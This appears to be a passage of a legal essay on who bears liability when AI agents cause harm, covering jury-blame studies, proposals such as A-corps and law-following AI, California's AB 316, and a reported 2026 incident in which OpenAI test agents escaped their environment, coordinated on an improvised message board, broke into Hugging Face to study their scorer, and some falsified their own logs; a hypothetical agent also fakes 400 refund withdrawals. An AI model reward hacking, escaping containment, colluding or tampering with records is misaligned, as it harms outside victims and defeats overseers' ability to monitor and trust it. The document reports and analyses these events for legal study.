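Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied who people see as the cause when an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Participants in the UK and the US rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, they rated the user at 87 and the AI at 47. When the user had only asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose to hack the accounts, the user's rating fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74.

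Giving the AI still more autonomy barely changed the ratings. In a third version, the user only mentioned wanting funds for a political campaign, and the AI decided on its own to pursue money and power. The ratings were 49 for the user and 73 for the AI. These participants cared mainly about whether the user had chosen the harmful method. That would help the hotel owner, who asked for an empty backlog, not false withdrawals.

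The AI still received less blame than a person in the same role did. When the researchers reversed the roles, so that an AI asked a man to make money quickly and he chose to hack the banks, the man's blame was 94.

A further experiment added a developer to the story. In the version with the vague request, the developer had not tested the system properly, and the user had gone shopping while it ran. Participants rated the developer's blame at 82, the AI's at 68 and the user's at 36. The user's blame was 13 points lower than in the version without a developer, and the rating of how far the user caused the harm fell from 51 to 38. The ratings of the AI did not change significantly. The user's blame fell even though leaving the AI unsupervised was a new reason to criticise the user. But different participants rated the two versions, the fall was only just statistically significant, and the story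 described a negligent developer. If the developer had tested its system thoroughly, the user's blame might have fallen less.

The effect may not require another company. When the researchers described the AI as a language model directing a separate tool, the user's blame for the vague request fell from 50 to 28. A jury that hears about a long chain of agents might therefore blame the user less for the same conduct. The hotel owner's share might rise if the guests sued only the owner and the platform, because the jury would have no developer to blame.

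A jury would not necessarily give the AI most of the fault, despite its high ratings. Carro and Lagnado asked participants about blame in the ordinary sense and had them rate each party separately, so one party's score did not reduce another's. Nguyen and colleagues taught participants a legal definition and required the shares of fault to add up to 100%. Most of those participants gave the AI no fault at all.

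In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) think that blame aimed at an AI can help investigators find the people responsible. Complaints that nobody understands the system suggest its makers explained it badly. Complaints that the system overruled someone suggest an institution gave it too much authority, and moral outrage suggests its design or use broke a shared standard. One of the mock jurors reasoned similarly, assigning the AI 35% of the fault for deleting the files but saying it could do so only within the limits its deployer had set. Before jurors assign percentages, a judge could ask which human decision they have in mind. However, Killoran and Park offer their account of blame as an interpretation and have not tested whether using it would produce better verdicts.

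These experiments all use vignettes, short written stories whose facts participants must accept. Real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers dispute the facts, then argue with one another before reaching a verdict. That discussion might weaken or strengthen any tendency to blame the user. The mock jurors were all graduates, and the victims in their cases had all contributed to their own losses. The booking guests did not contribute to theirs, so a jury would have less reason to shift blame to them. Nguyen and colleagues also treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so their results cannot predict how a jury would split fault between the developer and the platform. Carro and Lagnado used a single crime and asked for opinions, with no money at stake.

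### Joint liability for careless deployers and users

Jurors might adjust their fault percentages to help a victim if they know that a small change will decide whether the victim gets paid. The third phase of the Nguyen experiment tested for this under four rules with sharp cut-offs. Two were forms of joint and several liability, one covering any defendant at fault and the other only a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. The other two denied all compensation, one to victims with any fault and the other to victims with at least 50%. A comparison group learned only about rules under which payments rise and fall gradually with fault.

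None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect by itself. Together, they made a verdict on the victim's side of the cut-off about 4 percentage points more likely. Only 10 of 258 verdicts under these rules crossed a cut-off between the second and third phases, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of the participants whose verdicts crossed mentioned the money in their explanations. One raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, assuming without any basis in the case that the company had told the user the manuscript would be safe. Another cut a victim's share from 50% to 49% and gave essentially the same reasons as before.

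These results are reassuring about ordinary joint and several liability, because most of the relevant verdicts initially assigned the deployer no fault, which put them on the unfavourable side of that rule's cut-off. They are weaker evidence about the rule that denies compensation to a victim with any fault, because only 23% of the relevant verdicts started within the range where the researchers thought jurors would be tempted to change their minds.

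Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and together cause a single harm that can't be divided between them. A party that took reasonable care would owe nothing. Defendants in Nevada and Oregon generally pay only their own shares, but both states already make a similar exception for some environmental harm. The EU's product liability directive takes a similar approach to defective products. The researchers accept that their proposal could slow down smaller AI companies, but expect the stronger incentive to prevent harm to outweigh this.

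Under the proposal, a careless platform would have to cover a careless owner's $6,000 share of the booking guests' loss. It is less clear whether the guests could also collect that money from the developer, which trained the model but did not deploy the agent. If jurors found the guests 10% at fault for not chasing their refunds, the award would still fall by $3,000, and no defendant would have to make up the difference.

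## Legal duties for the agent itself

Dividing the loss by fault works only if somebody was at fault. Suppose the developer in the booking case had tested its model and warned the platform about shortcuts, the platform had required guests to confirm withdrawals, and the hotel owner had read the morning report. The agent might still have found a trick nobody expected, such as emailing guests at 3 a.m. and treating an hour's silence as confirmation. If everyone had taken reasonable care, the guests would recover nothing in negligence.

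In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that the law should also act on the agent in such cases. An agent is useful because people don't supervise every decision it makes. If a clerk needed six minutes to check each of the 400 closures, checking them all would take 40 hours, and the platform would gain little from using the agent. People can't reliably predict the agent's decisions either, partly because nobody fully controls what a model learns in training. Arbel and colleagues compare training to scolding a puppy that urinates indoors, which may learn to avoid the living room but still urinate in the bedroom.

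They also compare an AI agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Walmart should sometimes pay, for instance if a manager encouraged the violence. But it would be perverse if the law could hold only Walmart liable, because the employee knows about the attack in advance and can prevent it with no effort or expense. The argument requires only that AI agents pursue goals and change course when one route becomes less advantageous, not that they are conscious or fear punishment.

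### Thin and thick identity

Before a court can penalise an agent, it has to know which agent acted. Arbel and colleagues show why this is difficult with an example set in 2030. You tap "Yes" when Claude offers to speed up your home internet. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on GPT-7 and sends out small Qwen agents to examine nearby routers, while Alexa coordinates the work. Three months later, two FBI agents knock on your door. Your network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's, because one of the AI agents entered default passwords. The Qwen agents no longer exist. The logs record that one Claude build authorised a connection, but nobody admits to running it.

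Thin identity links an agent's act to a human. In this story, investigators could use it to find out whether the unidentified Claude agent was working for you, for a network-mapping company or for a stranger. They need to know this before they can ask whether a person was careless.

Thick identity picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals. The original Claude and its seventeen copies might be one agent or eighteen, depending on whether they pursue the same goals. Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why this matters. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, Anna might confess to Betty's wrongs, or transfer her own money to Betty before a court can seize it. A court would then have to penalise both twins.

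### How an A-corp would work

Arbel and colleagues propose solving both problems with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. The booking platform's founder, for example, could set one up to handle disputes.

The founder registers the A-corp and discloses who owns it. A public registry gives it a unique number and records the digital keys that can act in its name. The founder hands the main key to a managing AI, which can then sign contracts, spend the A-corp's money and settle its lawsuits. The manager issues narrower permissions, called tokens, to other agents. One agent might be able to read complaints, and another might be able to pay refunds of up to $100. A bank or customer can check a token against the registry, and a transaction outside the token's limits fails.

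Anything an agent does with valid credentials counts as the A-corp's act. An employer can sometimes argue that a rogue employee was acting outside the job, as Morrisons did, but an A-corp could not make that argument about one of its agents.

The A-corp owns money and computing power, and anyone it harms can sue it. If it loses, the court can seize what it owns. The founder would normally lose no more than their stake in the company. Courts could hold the founder personally liable if they had given it too little capital, mixed its money with personal funds, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing. A person who negligently created the harmful AI would also remain liable. Arbel and colleagues are willing to drop limited liability if experience shows that it protects owners too well.

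The A-corp is also supposed to produce thick identity without anyone having to examine an AI's goals. An AI needs money and computing power to achieve almost anything, so a managing AI has a reason to share control of them only with agents that will use them as it would. For example, one copy of Claude might be told to book a flight to Istanbul and another to book one to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the main key, it might let the other research airport taxis, but it would not give it the travel budget. A-corps whose managers share control badly will run out of money. Over time, the surviving companies should be those whose agents have compatible goals.

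Parts of this scheme already exist. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise organisations that software governs, and several American states allow an AI system to run a limited liability company. Tennessee has also passed a law against AI personhood, but an A-corp might be compatible with such a law because the legal person is the company, not the AI.

Arbel and colleagues expect that the law will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for agents that deal with the public. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, as a customer does. Under a compulsory system, businesses would have to check agents' credentials, much as banks check their customers' identities.

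### Would the threat of losing assets make an agent obey the law?

The argument for the A-corp also assumes that an agent with something to lose will obey the law. Even an agent that weighs costs perfectly will do so only if courts make violations expensive enough. Suppose the founder's A-corp earns $50 for each dispute it closes. Closing 100 honestly brings in $5,000, while closing all 400 dishonestly brings in $20,000. If all 120 wronged guests claim their $250, the A-corp pays $30,000 and ends up $15,000 worse off than if it had been honest. If only 48 claim, it pays $12,000 and ends up $3,000 better off, ignoring any lost business.

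The founder can weaken the threat further by withdrawing the profits. If the A-corp holds only $4,000 when the guests sue, it can't lose more than that. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that an owner might take out all the assets as dividends and close the company. They reply that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to let its AIs spend some of the money on their own goals, as a kind of salary. But an owner would have to be confident that those goals were harmless, and the case for A-corps starts from the premise that an AI's goals are hard to know.

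The A-corp is better suited to long-running agents than to an agent chasing a short-term metric. A managing AI with a long project will need money next year, so it has a reason to avoid lawsuits. The booking agent had its perfect score by morning, and if it cared about nothing beyond that score, a judgment six months later would not affect its choice.

The selection argument has a similar weakness. It explains why surviving A-corps would be coherent, but not why they would be lawful, since a well-run fraud ring is coherent too. Lawful A-corps should outlast the others if courts detect most harms and make the A-corps responsible pay for them, but if courts detect few, the survivors may be those that hide harm best.

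Credentials are also less useful against harm to strangers. A bank would require a token before paying out money, but an agent would not need one to get into a router with a default password. Some of the worst acts could therefore leave no signature tying them to an A-corp.

Arbel and colleagues have put a simulation online to show that language models change their choices as legal penalties change. This supports the idea that a model can take a stated penalty into account, but finding out whether real sanctions would change an agent's conduct in the middle of a task needs a separate experiment.

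They also consider an agent that behaves well until it is rich enough to do serious damage. They reply that an A-corp's wealth would be easier to see and confiscate than wealth an agent acquired in secret, and that other A-corps would have reasons to defend the system. The law professor Lynn LoPucki, whom they cite, would instead ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that such businesses would mostly be useful for crime.

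### Duties without rights

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) proposes treating an AI agent as a "legal actor", meaning something that the law regards as taking its own actions and that has legal duties. The agent would not be a legal person, because it would have no rights, including property rights.

O'Keefe et al. argue that an entity can have rights without duties, or duties without rights. Infants and people in comas have rights but few or no duties, because they cannot reason about the law and adjust their behaviour. An AI agent that can do so could have duties even if the law did not recognise the agent's interests. O'Keefe et al. acknowledge that the historical precedent is troubling, since enslaved people had legal duties without rights, and they reject it as a model. They also note that people may be tempted to give agents rights too once agents matter economically and socially.

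The proposal differs from the A-corp in why the agent obeys the law. O'Keefe et al. warn about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to whoever they work for and obey the law only when breaking it risks too great a penalty. The A-corp relies on this kind of obedience, whereas O'Keefe et al. want developers to build agents that refuse to break the law even when they could get away with it. If that worked, the booking agent would refuse to record a false withdrawal whether or not a guest was likely to sue.

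In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) finds it legally workable to give AI agents duties of their own, with Spain's entities without legal personality as a precedent. But he doubts that developers can build in lasting legal compliance, based on alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend. Over-optimisation is one reason for doubt, since a model might learn to look compliant on whatever test its developer uses.

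Giving the agent a legal duty would not by itself compensate the guests. O'Keefe et al. say they are not proposing to change the background rules on liability for harm from AI agents. But a duty could help the guests indirectly. O'Keefe (2025) points out in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that vicarious liability requires a legal wrong, which an agent can commit only if it has a duty to break. If a legislature gave agents duties and extended employers' vicarious liability to cover them, the platform would be liable for the agent's wrongs as it would be for a night clerk's.

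A court could avoid creating a new legal status for agents by asking whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. That is easy to answer for 400 false records. O'Keefe thinks it will become harder as agents copy themselves, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase their own memories, because no human could do these things. For most cases like the booking platform's, this test is probably good enough.

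### Personhood as a practical tool

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society assigns to solve practical problems. It proposes splitting the bundle rather than choosing between full legal personhood and none. An AI might be able to make contracts and face sanctions without having the right to vote or being considered conscious.

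Leibo and colleagues' main example of this approach is a ship. A shipowner may live abroad or hide behind several companies, so maritime law lets a claimant sue the vessel itself. A court can arrest the ship and, if the owner doesn't settle the claim, sell it to pay the judgment. In their hypothetical AI case, an agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, a court could seize its money or its registered right to operate.

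They doubt that requiring every agent to have a human sponsor would be enough, because sponsors can die, disappear or conceal themselves. Even a known owner might avoid liability by arguing that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. For agents with an owner, they suggest a fund like the Roman *peculium*, which a slave owner set aside for a slave's business and which limited the owner's liability. The agent's owner would have to deposit money or buy insurance before using the agent.

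The A-corp always has a human owner, so it does not cover the case that Leibo and colleagues address, an agent without one. Their comparison with a ship is weak in one respect, because a ship under arrest stays in the harbour, while an agent under sanction might copy itself and obtain new credentials. Leibo and colleagues accept this and would restrict what the copies could do. They also suggest milder penalties for an agent's supervisors and the organisation it works in, to give others a reason to watch it.

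### The case for leaving duties with people

The law professor Jack Balkin argued in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties "among human beings" when robots and AI systems cause benefits or injuries. Balkin cited Ryan Calo, who saw little to gain from pretending that the robots of the time had anything like intent. Arbel and colleagues quote both as leading statements of the view they oppose. Calo's description of the technology is dated, but Balkin's question does not depend on it. Even if an agent chooses its own methods, a legislature can still decide that only people and companies should be liable for the results.

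In *The Phantom Agent*, a paper from Stanford's CodeX centre, Gervais and Nay (2026) develop this position for today's agents. They accept much of Arbel and colleagues' account of how agents behave, and cite experiments in which AI agents persisted with a goal after repeated failures and devised negotiating strategies. But they deny that the law must therefore hold the agent responsible.

They argue that legal intent has never depended only on what is in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a Virginia man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he was joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested that he was serious. Courts also convict companies of crimes that require intent, although companies have no minds. When software makes a contract that no human reviews, the decision to use the software for trading supplies the intent. A court could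 likewise treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and assign the consequences to a person or company.

The law firm Jones Walker summarises the paper's criteria for doing so. According to Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a court would consider five factors:

- how far the agent's conduct departed from what a human told it to do
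- whether it kept pursuing its goal in the face of obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to trust or rely on it
- whether anyone can explain or reconstruct its behaviour
- whether it worked in a high-risk setting or with vulnerable people.

In the booking case, the gap between "clear the backlog" and 400 false withdrawals is wide, but hotel refunds are hardly a high-risk setting. Lee and colleagues caution that the factors are not an established legal test. The paper also leaves the difficult choice among developer, deployer and user to other rules.

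No-fault liability for people can reduce harm even when nobody could have prevented a particular act, because it can change whether and how they use the agent. A platform that must pay for every bad closure may go back to clerks, limit the agent to small claims or buy a better model. Arbel and colleagues object that making people pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented does not deter anyone, but this is true only of the individual decision. The case for acting on the agent is stronger when no responsible person can be found or made to pay.

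### What California's AB 316 leaves open

California's Assembly Bill 316, which stops defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy, follows Balkin's approach. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) describes the bill as a precaution. The committee knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully, and cited Air Canada's argument about its chatbot as an example of an attempt. Business groups feared that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation or someone else's fault. According to *AB 316*, a later legislative analysis, the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

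The final text, as FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces it, preserves two things:

- any other affirmative defence, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability
- other evidence relevant to the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

An affirmative defence is a reason for a defendant to escape some or all liability even if the claimant's case is otherwise sound, such as that the claim came too late. Defendants can still dispute the claimant's case directly, because the law creates no strict liability and claimants must prove every element of their claim.

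In the booking case, the developer could not defend itself against the guests' claims by saying that the model acted on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen false withdrawals, that the platform's closure target caused them, or that the platform and the hotel owner were more at fault. Some of the evidence for these arguments would also support the barred defence, so judges will have to separate the two uses. For example, a log showing that the agent invented the trick without instruction does not by itself excuse the developer, but it might help to show that the trick was unforeseeable.

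A-corps could complicate this because AB 316 lets a defendant argue that another "entity" was at fault, and a registered company is an entity. A platform that hired an A-corp might therefore argue that the A-corp was mostly to blame, which it could not argue about an AI agent with no legal status. If the A-corp had little money, the amount the guests recovered could depend on whether the other defendants had to cover its share.

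### The booking platform and its agent

Thin identity would add little for the 120 guests, because they already know which platform they booked through. Thick identity would also add little, because a single agent closed the files in one night. An A-corp's narrow tokens might have prevented the loss if they had blocked withdrawals that the guest had not confirmed, but the platform could have set the same restriction without creating a company.

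The guests could be worse off if an A-corp were the only defendant. They would share its $4,000, or about $33 each, and would have to seek the rest from the founder or the platform. Under a no-fault rule for deployers, the platform would owe them the full $250 each. Requiring every A-corp to hold enough money or insurance would reduce the shortfall, though someone would have to estimate the possible harm in advance.

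Acting on the agent becomes more useful if the platform disappears. Suppose the platform goes out of business, but the agent keeps settling disputes on prepaid servers and $12,000 remains in an account. Under the ship rule, a court could stop the agent and divide the money among the guests, who would get $100 each.

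## Whether the harm was foreseeable: the Hugging Face intrusion and California's lawsuit

California's Assembly Bill 316 still lets a company argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm its AI agent caused. Defendants will probably use that argument often in over-optimisation cases, because the method the agent finds usually surprises its developers.

Failing to foresee an agent's trick is not enough to avoid liability in negligence, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case decided by the House of Lords in 1963, post office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy explored it with one of the lamps, the lamp fell in, and an explosion burned him badly. The boy won because, although nobody would have predicted an explosion, it was easy to predict that a lamp might burn a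 child.

Foreseeability therefore depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the harm. In the booking case, the guests would say that an agent under pressure to close disputes had closed some of them wrongly, which anyone who had read about reward hacking could have foreseen. The platform would say that an agent had invented 400 withdrawals in one night, which sounds much less predictable. Courts have no formula for choosing between such descriptions, but they could sensibly ask whether a description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. "The agent may record withdrawals that guests never made" passes this test because the platform could ask the guests, while "software sometimes goes wrong" is too vague to suggest any precaution.

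### The intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents left their test environment and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

Hugging Face logged about 17,600 actions by the attackers, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The agents got into five customer datasets. They also downloaded four private code repositories, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

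### What OpenAI knew before the intrusion

OpenAI's technical report is useful for judging foreseeability because it describes the warnings as well as the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff knew then |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training runs could not get files they needed. One tried to reach the internet without permission, and others began leaving notes for one another. | OpenAI does not mention anyone noticing. |
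| About 26 May | Agents got onto the internet without permission. | An internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run took control of an internal service. | A security alert led responders to the run and its message board. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents made the service unavailable. | Responders found an administrator-level compromise and took the service offline. |
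| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. | The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the message board's significance. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face. | OpenAI had not detected the intrusion. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to check on its own data. | OpenAI did not know that its agents were involved. |
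| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. | Staff saw no link to Hugging Face. |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence. | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible. |

OpenAI knew less in May about what its agents were doing than it does now. After the attack, it searched the records of millions of runs and came to understand events that may have looked trivial at the time or that nobody saw. An unnoticed event counts against OpenAI only if a careful company would have been watching for it.

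The alert of 27 June is much stronger evidence because people did investigate it. They traced the activity to the evaluation and found that its agents were communicating through a service meant for something else. From then on, OpenAI had good reason to expect agents in this test might interfere with systems outside their task. It could still say that only its own systems had been affected so far. But by then an internal team had also seen agents reach the internet without permission, so a careful company would have considered what they might do to other people's computers.

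OpenAI's response on 5 and 6 July helps its case. It revoked the agents' credentials, restricted the requests they could make to the service and reported the weakness to the service's maker. The agents later got out through a different weakness that nobody had known about. Like the explosion in the manhole, this concerns how the harm happened, so it does not make the harm unforeseeable. It is more relevant to whether OpenAI took reasonable care. To show that it did, OpenAI would have to explain why it restarted the tests two days after finding the compromise, when the people in charge did not understand how the agents had been working together.

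The leaders' ignorance is a weak defence. The law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as known to their company, and the 27 June responders had found the message board. If their findings never reached the people who decided to resume testing, that may itself show a lack of care.

A court would also have to guard against hindsight. A large laboratory's monitoring tools may produce many alerts a day, most of them harmless, and the responders had to judge this one without knowing what would follow. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This appeal to hindsight is fair for May, when the signals were faint, but less persuasive for July, after OpenAI had found agents with administrator-level control of one of its systems.

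### Reward hacking and persistence

OpenAI says the agents were reward hacking, looking for the solutions online instead of solving the tasks. It calls the incident "a rare and unexpected confluence of events" and names three of them: impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

The first two were fairly predictable. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model has ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and they were more likely to join the board when their tasks were harder or when they had more room to reason. OpenAI had given some of them far more room than its products allow, to measure their maximum ability. An agent with an impossible task, plenty of time and a score to earn has few options except to look for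 another way to get the score. Li and colleagues' clinical-trial agent was in much the same position when it altered patients' records to meet an unreachable target.

OpenAI's training had also rewarded this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to set the time on a post on a mock social media site that offered no way to do this. It took control of the computer it was running on, changed the time and was again rewarded. OpenAI's later review found that cheating rose over the training runs behind the incident, and that probing of systems outside the task rose in at least one of them.

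OpenAI found these trends only after the attack, so they don't prove that it knew about them in July, but they do show what it could have found by looking. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem that affects every leading language model, and cites its own work on it from a decade ago. A company has no general duty to examine everything it stores, but a developer that knows its models tend to cheat, and is about to test their hacking skills with safeguards off, has a particular reason to check how they have been cheating.

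The agents' cooperation was harder to foresee. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking someone without authorisation. It had trained its models to work together using an official tool, and its later review found rare cases in training where agents improvised their own channels. Few people would have predicted from this that hundreds of agents with separate tasks would organise an attack. But one agent breaking into an outside company would have been the same kind of harm, so the novelty of the group gives OpenAI little defence in negligence, though it might help explain why the existing safeguards failed.

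OpenAI also describes precautions that would have helped. When it ran the tests with the instructions and software that surround its public products, the models' tendency to compromise systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some experiments. OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which software checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning what to look for. Still, the company already had such monitoring in July and used it mainly on its internal coding agents, not on research runs like this one.

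### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' records: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company.

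They found that about 1,200 agents had joined the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI meant to keep every agent isolated. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face. Once the attack began, more than 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined in.

Their account of the motive differs from OpenAI's. The agents could already generate the secret codes that counted as correct answers, but they believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes and would fail any agent that had cheated. The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal solutions. Many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. On this account, the agents had given up on the task and were working only on the score, which makes the intrusion an even clearer case of over-optimisation. The difference has little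 effect on foreseeability, because an agent would have reason to search outside the test whether it was looking for answers or studying its scorer.

Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help the others. The test instructions clearly required agents to use only the intended weakness, and an agent would fail if it used another approach. OpenAI could cite those instructions as a precaution, but they count for less because the training records suggest that its models did not reliably follow instructions under pressure.

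At least a fifth of the agents studied showed an interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% falsified some entries, apparently only as small tests. In the cases the researchers saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not the staff. But the falsified entries could also have misled a person reading the records, so a developer that relies on such records for oversight has to consider how an agent might alter them.

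The researchers put the share of impossible tasks at about 30–40%, citing an estimate by the benchmark's creators. If OpenAI had seen such an estimate before the tests, it would have known that many of its thousands of agents could not honestly reach their target. It could have removed the doubtful tasks or let the agents report them as impossible without losing marks.

The investigation has important limits. The three researchers had far too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove confidential information from their report. They say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

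The agreed scope matters more for foreseeability than these weaknesses do. It excluded the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The researchers could therefore confirm much of what the agents did, but not what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June. The evidence of what staff knew then comes mostly from OpenAI, which is now a defendant. A court could order the company to produce the messages in which the on-call staff discussed the alert of 27 June.

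### California's claims

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unidentified defendants. No court has ruled on its allegations.

The state makes two legal claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control while it was breaking its internal policies. The second is public nuisance, meaning interference with rights shared by a community or a substantial number of people. The state says OpenAI's testing endangers any computer or network connected to the internet.

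The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the preceding weeks. OpenAI could have ignored a sign only if its staff saw it, as they saw the alert of 27 June, whereas it could have missed one simply by failing to notice what a careful company would have noticed, which may better describe the events of early May. Either can support a finding of negligence, but ignoring a known danger is worse and would fit better with the claim that OpenAI misled the public.

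California and OpenAI give different accounts of how the company found out. According to the California Attorney General, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI writes that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation, and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day. Even by OpenAI's account, Hugging Face had announced the attack three days before that alert.

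According to the complaint, OpenAI has also told the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The dates of these incidents matter more than their number. If OpenAI knew of 40 before it resumed testing on 7 July, it could hardly call another one unexpected. If it discovered most of them later by searching old records, they are better evidence of how common the problem was than of what the company knew.

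Some of the alleged incidents happened well before July. According to EconoTimes, the state alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software, in May and June. RubyGems suspended new registrations from 12 to 16 May, and its administrators removed more than 500 packages. The state also alleges that agents made about 17,000 edits to the website DseWiki during those months. If OpenAI knew by June that its agents had caused such problems, it could no longer say that earlier incidents had affected only its own systems. But the incidents would be much weaker evidence of what OpenAI could foresee if nobody had traced them to the company by then.

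California says it cannot establish the full history because OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages. Several other states have jointly demanded more information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Remedies and OpenAI's reply

California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the nuisance. It also seeks the return of improperly obtained money or property, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties. According to Xinhua, the penalty would be $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, so the total would depend on how the court counted violations. It would be $400,000 if each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each of the two named defendants, and $88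 million if each of the 17,600 actions against Hugging Face counted that way. The lower sum would be small for OpenAI, so the orders to change its testing may matter more than the penalties.

Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. Pusateri added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general.

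The complaint of unequal treatment has some basis, since Bonta sued only one company. By contrast, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other private groups name Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). But OpenAI's reply may weaken its position on foreseeability, because if every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it. It would do better to argue that its precautions were as good as anyone's, though a court could still find the whole industry's practice careless.

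Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, as The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The court may never apply the negligence test to these accusations, because neither of the state's claims is for negligence. Hugging Face would probably need to bring its own claim to recover the full cost of investigating and repairing the damage. The state's evidence about what OpenAI knew would be very useful in that claim.

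### The same intrusion with three companies

*California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes Bonta as saying at a press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines." He put responsibility on the people who create and operate the machines. In this case they all worked for OpenAI, which trained the models, built the agents and set the task. Because OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user, a court can find that the harm was foreseeable without deciding which of the three should have foreseen it.

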